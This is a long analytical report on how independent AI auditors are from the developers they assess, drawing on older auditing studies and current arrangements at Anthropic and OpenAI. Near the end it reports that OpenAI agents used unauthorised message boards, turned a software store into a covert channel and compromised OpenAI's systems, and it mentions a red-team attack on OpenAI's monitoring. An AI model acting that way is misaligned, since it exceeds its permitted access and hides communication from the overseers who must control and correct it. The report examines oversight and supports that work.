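| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new rules thus removed about 80% of the false reports. If the auditors made no false accusations, these figures imply that they reported about 35% of violations under the old rules and 86% under the new ones. In the repeated-audit game, if nothing else limited detection, raising p from 0.35 to 0.86 would cut the premium needed to keep an impatient developer (δ = 0.5) honest from 3.9 to 2.2 times the cost of its promise.

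In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms audited plants under both the old and new rules, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants under the new rules. The reform therefore didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors. This result also counts against the most pessimistic reading of Bazerman's argument, because any sympathy these auditors had for their clients didn't stop them from reporting higher pollution when their pay didn't depend on pleasing those clients.

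About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also emitting less pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. But the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Honest reports probably changed behaviour only at the dirtiest plants because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities more than 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

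Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show which of them mattered most. They have some weaker evidence about individual changes. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. After backchecks began at plants under the old rules, auditors who had recently been backchecked reported more accurately at those plants. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee without doing more work, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

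The reform didn't end false reporting. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, where only 14% belonged. About 30% of the plants filed no report in a given year, under either set of rules. Two years may be too short to show how people adapt, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors might eventually have colluded with the engineers who checked them. The researchers estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

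The trial is strong evidence that the way auditors get their work and pay can corrupt an audit system, and that changing it can repair much of the damage. It also shows that mandatory rotation isn't enough. The old rules already forced plants to change auditors every three years but let them choose the replacements.

### Factories, bonds and cars

No other study combines a randomized reform with independent measurements, but several have much larger samples and separate influences that the trial tested together.

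In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan weeks after auditors had certified it, and some died behind locked emergency exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied the auditors who check working conditions at factories that supply international brands. They analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009, comparing each factory with itself over time.

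Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. The brands nearly always decided who paid, and interviews suggested that a factory's record didn't influence the decision. The study can compare audits with each other, but it can't show how much they missed overall, because nobody repeated the inspections.

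These effects are much smaller than the ones in Gujarat. One possible reason is that a large auditing company with thousands of client factories loses little if one leaves, so k is low. Differences between audit teams also mattered nearly as much as money. Mixed-gender teams reported almost half a violation more than all-male teams, and seven extra training courses were associated with about one more violation. The fresh-eyes effect may partly reflect auditors' mistakes, since returning auditors may look where they looked last time. Unannounced audits found only 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could be chance, so the result gives little support to the theory that favours surprise inspections.

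Familiarity between auditor and client is a particular worry when audits are repeated. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but didn't default less often. The advantage was larger for companies with more reason to manipulate the information they gave the agency or to put pressure on it. Investors partly saw through this and paid less for these companies' bonds. The findings are consistent with auditors becoming more lenient and with clients learning how to pass. In either case, a tenth clean report from the same auditor may be weaker evidence than the first. The calculations in the last section didn't account for this, since they used the same chance of finding a breach for every audit.

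Credit ratings also provide the cleanest evidence on how the choice of who pays affects judgments. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until July 1974, when it too began charging issuers. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P began charging issuers, after which S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

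Both agencies were rating the same bonds, so a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues (2012) also find that S&P raised its ratings only where it had a reason to, on bonds that promised higher fees or had lower credit quality. But the comparison can't show which agency was right. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974 rather than too kind afterwards.

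Having someone other than the audited company pay doesn't guarantee neutrality either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors lean toward what those investors would like to hear. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. If customers or insurers paid for AI audits, the auditors might likewise favor them.

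Emissions testing in New York State shows that auditors can become more lenient when they compete for clients. Drivers there must have their cars tested, and private garages do the tests at a price the state sets. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, so garages had a reason to be lenient. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by just under 0.1 percentage points. Because 93% of cars passed, this was roughly one more pass for every hundred cars that should have failed.

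Nearby garages might resemble one another for reasons other than competition, so Bennett and colleagues looked at cases where competition shouldn't matter. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Competition also had almost no effect on tests of cars from 2001 onward, which were subject to a stricter rule that made one common trick harder. A test that is hard to fake can therefore keep an auditor's incentives from affecting its results. New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones, and a new AI auditor that needs its first large client may face similar pressure.

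### Andersen and Brumadinho

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until it collapsed in December 2001 amid an accounting fraud. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for consulting and other work. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) draw the usual lesson that Andersen ignored the fraud to protect a valuable client.

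The simple model doesn't predict this. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, and Enron provided less than 1% of it, so even a small chance of exposure should have kept the firm honest. But much of the career of the Houston partner who ran the Enron account depended on that one client. The model should therefore use the k of the person who decides what the report says. An auditor with many clients can still be vulnerable if it leaves each developer to one small team. It can reduce the danger by having somebody with no stake in the relationship approve the report.

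Andersen's penalty was as severe as the penalty in the model. In 2002, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in connection with the destruction of Enron documents, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. The threat of such a penalty doesn't deter people who don't expect to be caught or don't think they are doing anything wrong.

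In January 2019, a dam holding mining waste near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. A few months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable for its owner, the mining company Vale. According to Brazilian prosecutors, engineers at TÜV SÜD knew that the dam fell short of the recommended safety margin and feared losing other contracts with Vale. The prosecutors also said that Vale had replaced another consultancy after it refused to certify the dam. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility.

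If the prosecutors are right, one auditor did its job, but it made no difference because the people living below the dam never heard about the refusal. A rule that every refusal and every change of auditor must become public would have been more useful here than a more honest second auditor. Koivula and Tlaie cite the TÜV organizations, which grew out of German boiler inspections in the 1860s, as a model for AI. A long tradition of inspection evidently doesn't remove the conflict of interest by itself, but they also want a common fund to choose and pay the assessors, which Vale's inspectors didn't have.

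Two disasters prove little about how often audits fail, since nobody writes about certified dams that are still standing.

### When audits work although the client pays

Companies have paid their own accountants for well over a century, and investors still rely on the results. In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), Linda DeAngelo explained why that reliance might be justified. A large audit firm has more to lose from a scandal than it can gain by pleasing one client, so its size serves as collateral. This is the favorable case of the k and d condition.

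Some evidence supports her. Mark DeFond, Kannan Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) studied American companies in financial trouble, whose auditors had to decide whether to warn that the company might not survive. Few things an auditor can write are less welcome to a client. The researchers found no significant link between the consulting fees a company paid its auditor and the auditor's willingness to issue this warning. They concluded that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees.

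The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends the issuer-pays system of credit ratings as giving a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008, bonds with better ratings defaulted less often. This is a fair point, but an agency can rank bonds correctly and still rate all of them too highly. Someone deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release needs the rating itself to be accurate, whereas an investor choosing between two bonds cares mainly about which is rated higher.

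American audit regulation after Enron is the most relevant counterexample. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies still pay their auditors, and Congress didn't require them to rotate audit firms, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had spoken in favor of it. Instead, the act restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who may audit, inspects auditors' work and can fine them. In the simple model, the restrictions on consulting lower k somewhat and the inspections raise d.

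These inspections seem to have helped. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors whose clients sold shares in the United States, comparing those the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments wouldn't allow it. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that clients might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements once inspections were in place, which suggests that they trusted the numbers more.

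Neither study shows that client-paid audits are as good as audits that somebody else pays for, and countries that admit American inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't. But together the studies are good evidence that an auditor can sometimes be credible even when its client pays. Duflo and colleagues observed that even a very concentrated audit market hadn't kept American reporting reliable without oversight, so reputation alone can't be relied on to keep auditors honest. A developer may be able to go on paying its auditor if someone with the power to punish the auditor checks its work regularly.

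### What carries over to AI

Auditors of AI developers are probably also more lenient toward whoever chooses and pays them. This bias appeared in Indian factories, global supply chains and bond markets, which have different technologies and very different levels of corruption. But its size ranged from 8% fewer reported violations to a system in which auditors hid most violations, so these studies can't provide a numerical estimate for AI.

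Auditors can depend on developers for access as well as money. Some AI auditors refuse fees from developers but still need their permission to see unreleased models. An auditor that works with four leading developers would lose about a quarter of its most important work if one of them withdrew access, so k would be about 0.25 even without any fees. None of these studies measured this kind of dependence. It could be weaker than dependence on fees, since a nonprofit can pay its staff without any developer's help. It could also be stronger, because an auditor can replace a lost fee with money from another client, but only the developer can grant access to its models.

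Backchecks would be harder for AI audits than they were in Gujarat, where a second team could sample the same chimney with the same equipment a few days later, and a disagreement usually meant that the auditor had been wrong. Two capable teams can honestly disagree about whether an AI model would help someone make a weapon, as Wang and colleagues' scorers did about much simpler questions. A backcheck of an AI audit could still establish simpler facts, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it described, read the records it cited and reported every result. It would be better at exposing fraud and laziness than at exposing gentle wording, which is the most likely form of capture under the simple model.

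Random assignment requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, and most of them could measure the smoke from any textile plant. AI has far fewer auditors, with different specialities, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues expected this problem in complex settings such as financial auditing and suggested assignments of more than a year. Longer assignments make it more likely that an auditor grows too familiar with its client, but the 4% difference that Short and colleagues found would be a small drawback if the auditor understood the developer's systems.

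The Gujarat reform also relied on a government regulator, which assigned each plant its auditor and could cut off electricity to plants that polluted badly enough. An AI developer that dislikes its auditor can usually choose another or do without one.

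## How independent today's AI auditors are

An auditor that accepts no fees can still depend on the developer it audits. It may need the developer's permission to see unreleased models, and the developer may have chosen it over other candidates. Its staff may have friends, former colleagues or future employers inside the company. It may also share the developer's view of which dangers matter, in which case it can overlook the same things in good faith. Most of the evidence from older audit industries concerns financial dependence, which is probably the easiest kind to remove.

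### Who pays

METR gets most of its funding from donations. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). Its donors include foundations, rich individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept donations from employees of the leading developers. The free computing credits it gets from those companies are valuable, but it could now afford to buy at least some of that computing itself.

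AVERI, the auditing institute that Miles Brundage co-founded, has a similar policy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind, and that it refuses cash from leading developers and their executives but accepts credits. Its rule on individual donors is looser than METR's. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists several non-executive employees of leading developers among the institute's funders.

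Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is nearly the opposite. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025, when Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025).

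Accenture's revenue is roughly $70 billion a year. Even if all of Anthropic's billion went to Accenture, it would make up only about 0.3% of that, so the firm as a whole could easily afford to lose the evaluation work. But Enron also provided less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's revenue, and the partner who ran its account still had a lot to lose. A harsh report could also hurt the other parts of Accenture that earn money by helping companies adopt Claude.

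Anthropic said it was funding the work itself because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. That is a reasonable defence for one company acting urgently, but it is less convincing for the industry, since Koivula and Tlaie proposed a common fund in 2025 and the developers could have set one up themselves.

It is unclear whether OpenAI pays three of its four embedded assessors, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe the assessors' work and access but do not mention fees. The fourth assessor, METR, takes no money from AI companies and said it had accepted no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack.

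Of the four, Goodfire has the most to gain commercially from OpenAI's goodwill. It sells tools for studying the inside of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement thezvi compared to contract work. In the summer of 2026, a senior OpenAI executive proposed a price of more than $5 billion to buy Goodfire, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Altman took part in the talks, which ended without a deal. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more by selling its technology to several developers.

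The proposed price was over four times Goodfire's valuation in February. If staying on good terms with OpenAI raised the chance of such a sale by one percentage point, that increase would be worth about $37 million to Goodfire's shareholders. Anthropic also has a stake in Goodfire, but it invested only $1 million, so its stake matters much less.

### Why an unpaid auditor may still hold back

METR's donors presumably support it partly because it can see unreleased models and internal records. A developer could therefore reduce METR's income by withdrawing access, even if it has never paid METR. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

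The Hugging Face investigation provides some direct evidence about auditors' independence. METR and Redwood Research said they had edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also said that, when deciding how to draft, edit and redact the report, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They stood by their findings, and some of the edits may have just made the report fairer. But if auditors soften their reports, the changes would probably appear first in tone and emphasis, and these auditors acknowledged a pressure to soften theirs even though no fee was at stake.

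METR and Redwood were worried about future investigations in general, which makes the pressure harder to remove. A commercial auditor has no reason to concede more than the client's business is worth. An auditor that believes outside scrutiny could prevent a catastrophe may think it worthwhile to soften a sentence in order to be invited back, so its concern about safety can make it more dependent on access.

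Anthropic's system of access levels gives auditors another incentive to review it favourably. According to Reuters, SecureBio is at the lowest level, where it needs approval to publish, and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. It didn't make a favourable review a condition, but SecureBio knows that the people making that decision will have just read its review.

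### The developer's choice of auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their auditors, which can bias the results even if no auditor alters its findings. A developer can pick the candidate whose methods seem mildest, or one that specializes in something other than the developer's weakest area. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they speak to. Security is a legitimate reason to vet people. But in the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, differences between audit teams mattered nearly as much as who paid, so the right to reject individual auditors gives a developer considerable influence.

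Developers also tend to return to auditors they know. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR and Apollo among the outside testers of its o3 model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, completed four months before OpenAI announced the embedded programme. Experience with a company helps an auditor find problems, but Mählmann's study of credit ratings suggests it may also make the auditor more lenient.

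### The evaluators' minimum conditions

On September 18, 2026, the day Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, an association of twelve research organizations published an open letter on how such arrangements should work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had more than 200 signatories by October. It sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators have full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Developers don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and offer no payment or other reward that depends on the findings.
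- Each developer admits several evaluators with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Developers may redact reports only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
- Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
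- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from sensitive data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

The Forum had already produced AEF-1, a standard that sets terms for credible outside evaluations. Transluce, METR and SecureBio adopted it early. Brundage, whose colleagues at AVERI helped write it, calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one to settle practical questions, such as whether auditors should work on company laptops. AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its terms can look for an auditor that hasn't adopted it.

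The table compares the current arrangements on some of the points that the letter covers.

| Auditor and developer | Payment | Other business or ownership | Publication | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Free credits only | None reported | METR decides, with narrow redactions | Close to an employee's |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Extensive, through Accenture | Anthropic may approve reports | Not settled |
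| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | None reported | Anthropic approves reports | Narrow |
| METR at OpenAI | Free credits only | None reported | OpenAI may redact | One large training run |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | None reported | Two reports, with possible redactions | Selected models and records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | None reported | No results on internal-only models | Selected models and tests |
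| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI's takeover interest, Anthropic's small stake | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers | "Deep", but undefined |

None of these arrangements meets all five conditions. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest, but Anthropic keeps its model architecture off limits, a restriction the letter's exceptions don't cover. Nothing reported so far would stop Anthropic from ending METR's access after a bad report, either. Accenture clearly fails the first condition because it has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic's paying Accenture would not by itself break that condition, since the letter allows a fee that doesn't depend on the findings.

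Both companies do better on the second condition. Anthropic has three evaluators and is in talks with others, including Hugging Face, while OpenAI has four with different specialities. But auditors who each examine a different question can't check one another's answers.

The fourth condition also has a gap, because it protects evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information. Whichever account is correct, auditors learn less from staff who are afraid to speak.

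### The case against METR

Gyges's first piece of evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also said that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from the audit. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for the government, and banks can't refuse them.

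Gyges also faults METR for letting the comparison stand. METR had been more modest after its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* records that METR then denied having audited either model or having claimed to provide meaningful oversight.

The argument also concerns the source of the donations. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety work, and its main funders are investors in Anthropic. It supported the research centre from which METR emerged. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving financed. Gyges suspects, without claiming proof, that RAND and Coefficient Giving both expected the money to end up at METR.

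Even if that grant were entirely part of the recent $71 million, it would make up only 14% of it. But besides Coefficient Giving, METR has a similar link through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which it lists among its supporters. The fund's largest backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the criticism to most of the field. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities create evaluators, and that people move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried that AI could threaten human survival. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI and worked for the charity Longview Philanthropy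 before he co-founded Guidelight, one of the Forum's members. Longview also supports METR.

The auditors also have close ties to one another. Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, was a founding adviser to Transluce, and co-founded an AI insurance company that helps fund AVERI. Such ties may make auditors slower to criticize one another and more likely to miss the same problems, though they don't give any developer control over an auditor.

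Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the organizations that judged oil companies. He takes a test that METR's conflict-of-interest policy applies to the staff who work on an assessment, and applies it to the organization and its funders. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. METR might fail this test as an organization even if all of its staff passed.

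His map of these links doesn't show that any of them changed a finding, and he doesn't claim it does. He is concerned with legitimacy as well as actual influence. The concern about legitimacy is fair, because even an accurate auditor can't do much to make a developer's promises believable if much of the public distrusts the auditor.

### The reply

The best defence of METR's staffing is that expertise is scarce. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers. Barnes herself worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. If it excluded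 everyone with friends or former jobs at an AI company, it would have few candidates who could understand the evidence.

This explains the ties but doesn't remove their effects, and it doesn't excuse the avoidable ties. METR could rent an office elsewhere. It could also pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, as Gyges suggests, which wouldn't require scarce AI expertise.

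METR deserves some credit for disclosing its ties, but disclosure is a weak remedy. In experiments for *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and that the people they advised didn't discount it enough to offset the added bias.

The stronger reply is that METR has published findings its hosts would rather it had not, such as its critical review of May 2026. METR's *Updates* lists another example from October, when a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also corrected the impression Anthropic gave in August, when Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports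 that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one indicator, and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more.

This last finding is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because a higher estimate supported Amodei's existing public warnings that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. That was less convenient for the company, but she presented it as her own reading. A finding that Anthropic had broken a firm promise, or should hold back a profitable model, would be a much harder test of independence.

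The outlook that METR and Anthropic share could bias an audit in either direction. People who think AI might kill everyone are unlikely to excuse carelessness about that danger, but they may be more willing to accept that a careful company should keep building powerful models, and less interested in harms such as fraud or discrimination. Some signatories of the Forum's letter have quite different priorities, but they aren't the auditors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. These signatories include Arvind Narayanan, who doubts many of the catastrophic forecasts, and Joy Buolamwini, who is known for her work on racial and gender bias in facial recognition.

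### Few auditors and few developers

Most auditors can't replace one another, even though they outnumber developers. The Forum has twelve members, while six companies signed the White House Accord, including Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker. But SecureBio, for example, can't take over Goodfire's work on model internals, and of the six bodies in the table, only METR has arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

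Anthropic and OpenAI each employ thousands of people, far more than their auditors do. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, six of whom have access to Anthropic's systems. Apollo is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months.

A well-known auditor has some protection because there are few like it. If Anthropic expelled METR after a bad report, Anthropic would struggle to find a replacement with the same reputation, and the expulsion would be news. A new auditor has little of this protection, and developers could reduce METR's too. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion, meant to prevent leaks of intellectual property, would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

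A rule that limited each auditing organization to one developer would make auditors much more dependent on the developers they audit. Suppose METR divides its most important work equally among four developers, and a bad report has a 20% chance of ending its access to one of them. METR's expected loss from the report is then 5% of that work. If it could work with only one developer, the expected loss would be 20%. Limiting each employee to one developer instead would protect secrets with much less damage to METR's independence.

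### What evidence would show softening

When later incidents reveal auditors' mistakes, outsiders could check whether those mistakes tend to favour the developer. If honest mistakes are equally likely to favour either side, five in a row would all favour the developer by chance only about 3% of the time. But it could take years to find five clear mistakes. Short and colleagues had nearly 17,000 factory audits to study, and METR has published far fewer assessments.

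Comparing two auditors would give results sooner. A second team could examine the same records after agreeing never to work for that developer again, so it would have no future access to protect. If the regular auditor's conclusions were consistently milder, dependence on access would be a likely reason, although a difference in skill could also explain it. One could also check whether an auditor's tone changes shortly before a developer decides on the auditor's next contract or level of access.

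Successive drafts of a report could reveal whether its findings were softened, even in a single case. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote private reports for the participating developers, who approved which non-public information METR could disclose before it wrote the public version. An auditor could deposit every draft, along with the developer's comments, with a trusted third party. A reviewer with no stake in the relationship between auditor and developer could then separate factual corrections from changes that only made the findings sound less serious. The edits that METR and Redwood made to the Hugging Face report would be a good place to start.

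## What auditors are allowed and able to see

Even an auditor with no reason to go easy on a developer can miss a breach. To find one, the auditor must have access to evidence of the breach, examine that evidence, and understand it.

### What sets the chance of finding a breach

A breach can leave evidence in code, test results, internal messages or people's memories. Suppose an auditor is allowed to examine 60% of the places that could hold this evidence, has time to examine 30% of those, and recognises 80% of the breaches it comes across. Its chance of finding a given breach is then 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 14%. The chance that readers learn of the breach is lower still if the auditor's report may be softened or redacted.

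Doubling the auditor's staff would raise the chance of finding the breach from 0.14 to about 0.29. Opening the other 40% of the company to the same staff would leave it at 0.14, because they could examine no more material than before. These figures assume that the breach is equally likely to be anywhere in the company. A developer that breaks a promise deliberately, and knows which 40% is closed, can keep the evidence there, where no number of auditors will find it. Wide access therefore matters most when a developer has something to hide. If the developer is merely careless, the auditor's time and staff matter most.

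More access also gives auditors more to review. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six METR researchers can't audit a company like Anthropic, because they would get as much material as employees do and spend most of their time keeping up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports. Krell had seen the same thing in security audits, where two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time for and nobody looks at the rest. His argument is a good reason to doubt a report that finds no problems, but not a report of a breach, since a small sample is enough to prove that one happened.

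Auditors can save time if the developer's staff tell them where to look. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a developer's internal teams know their own systems deeply. Without their help, an outside auditor may spend its first weeks learning what an employee could explain in an afternoon.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits from AAL-1 to AAL-4 by how much confidence they can support. The level describes the audit, not the developer, so a company could pass an AAL-1 audit and fail an AAL-4 audit in the same month.

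At AAL-1, the auditor examines the system for a limited time, relies heavily on information from the company, and can draw conclusions mainly about that one system. A clean result means that the system the company supplied passed the auditor's tests, but the company could still be using a different version internally or have withheld an unfavorable document.

At AAL-2, the auditor sees more of the company's private information, depends less on its statements, and considers risks across the whole organisation. The auditor can compare managers' statements with internal records, which should expose honest mistakes and careless exaggerations, though a company that had falsified its records might still pass.

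At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would take progressively less on trust and cover all the relevant systems, procedures and risks. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4, where checking would be continuous. Doing so requires evidence the company can't fake. Records of computing use might help, because heavy use that no known training run explains would suggest a hidden run. But auditors would first have to know that the records were genuine. Brundage and colleagues consider neither level feasible yet.

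Auditors don't have to examine everything equally often. One proposal is to do thorough reviews of slow-changing areas, such as governance and safety culture, at intervals, add reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes from day to day.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the best existing practice to be at AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 for developers of advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Some of METR's work has features of both levels. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, the four developers supplied their internal models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting, and described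 how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whole companies for that report, as in an AAL-2 audit, but relied on them for most of the private evidence, as in an AAL-1 audit.

### Six days of investigating the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented example of how limits on access and time affect an audit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the findings and the conditions under which the investigators worked.

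On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, on contract to METR, then spent two days at OpenAI. OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time, to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI chose the period the investigators would examine, June 26 to July 13. This left out earlier and later activity, since its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs. Within these limits, the investigators could learn a lot about the agents but little about whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

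OpenAI supplied 1.2 million entries from the software store that the agents had turned into a message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long, a token being a word or part of a word. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 250 hours to read a transcript of five million tokens. Three people dividing it between them could not finish it in six twelve-hour days.

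The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were studying, which could make its behaviour look more innocent than it was.

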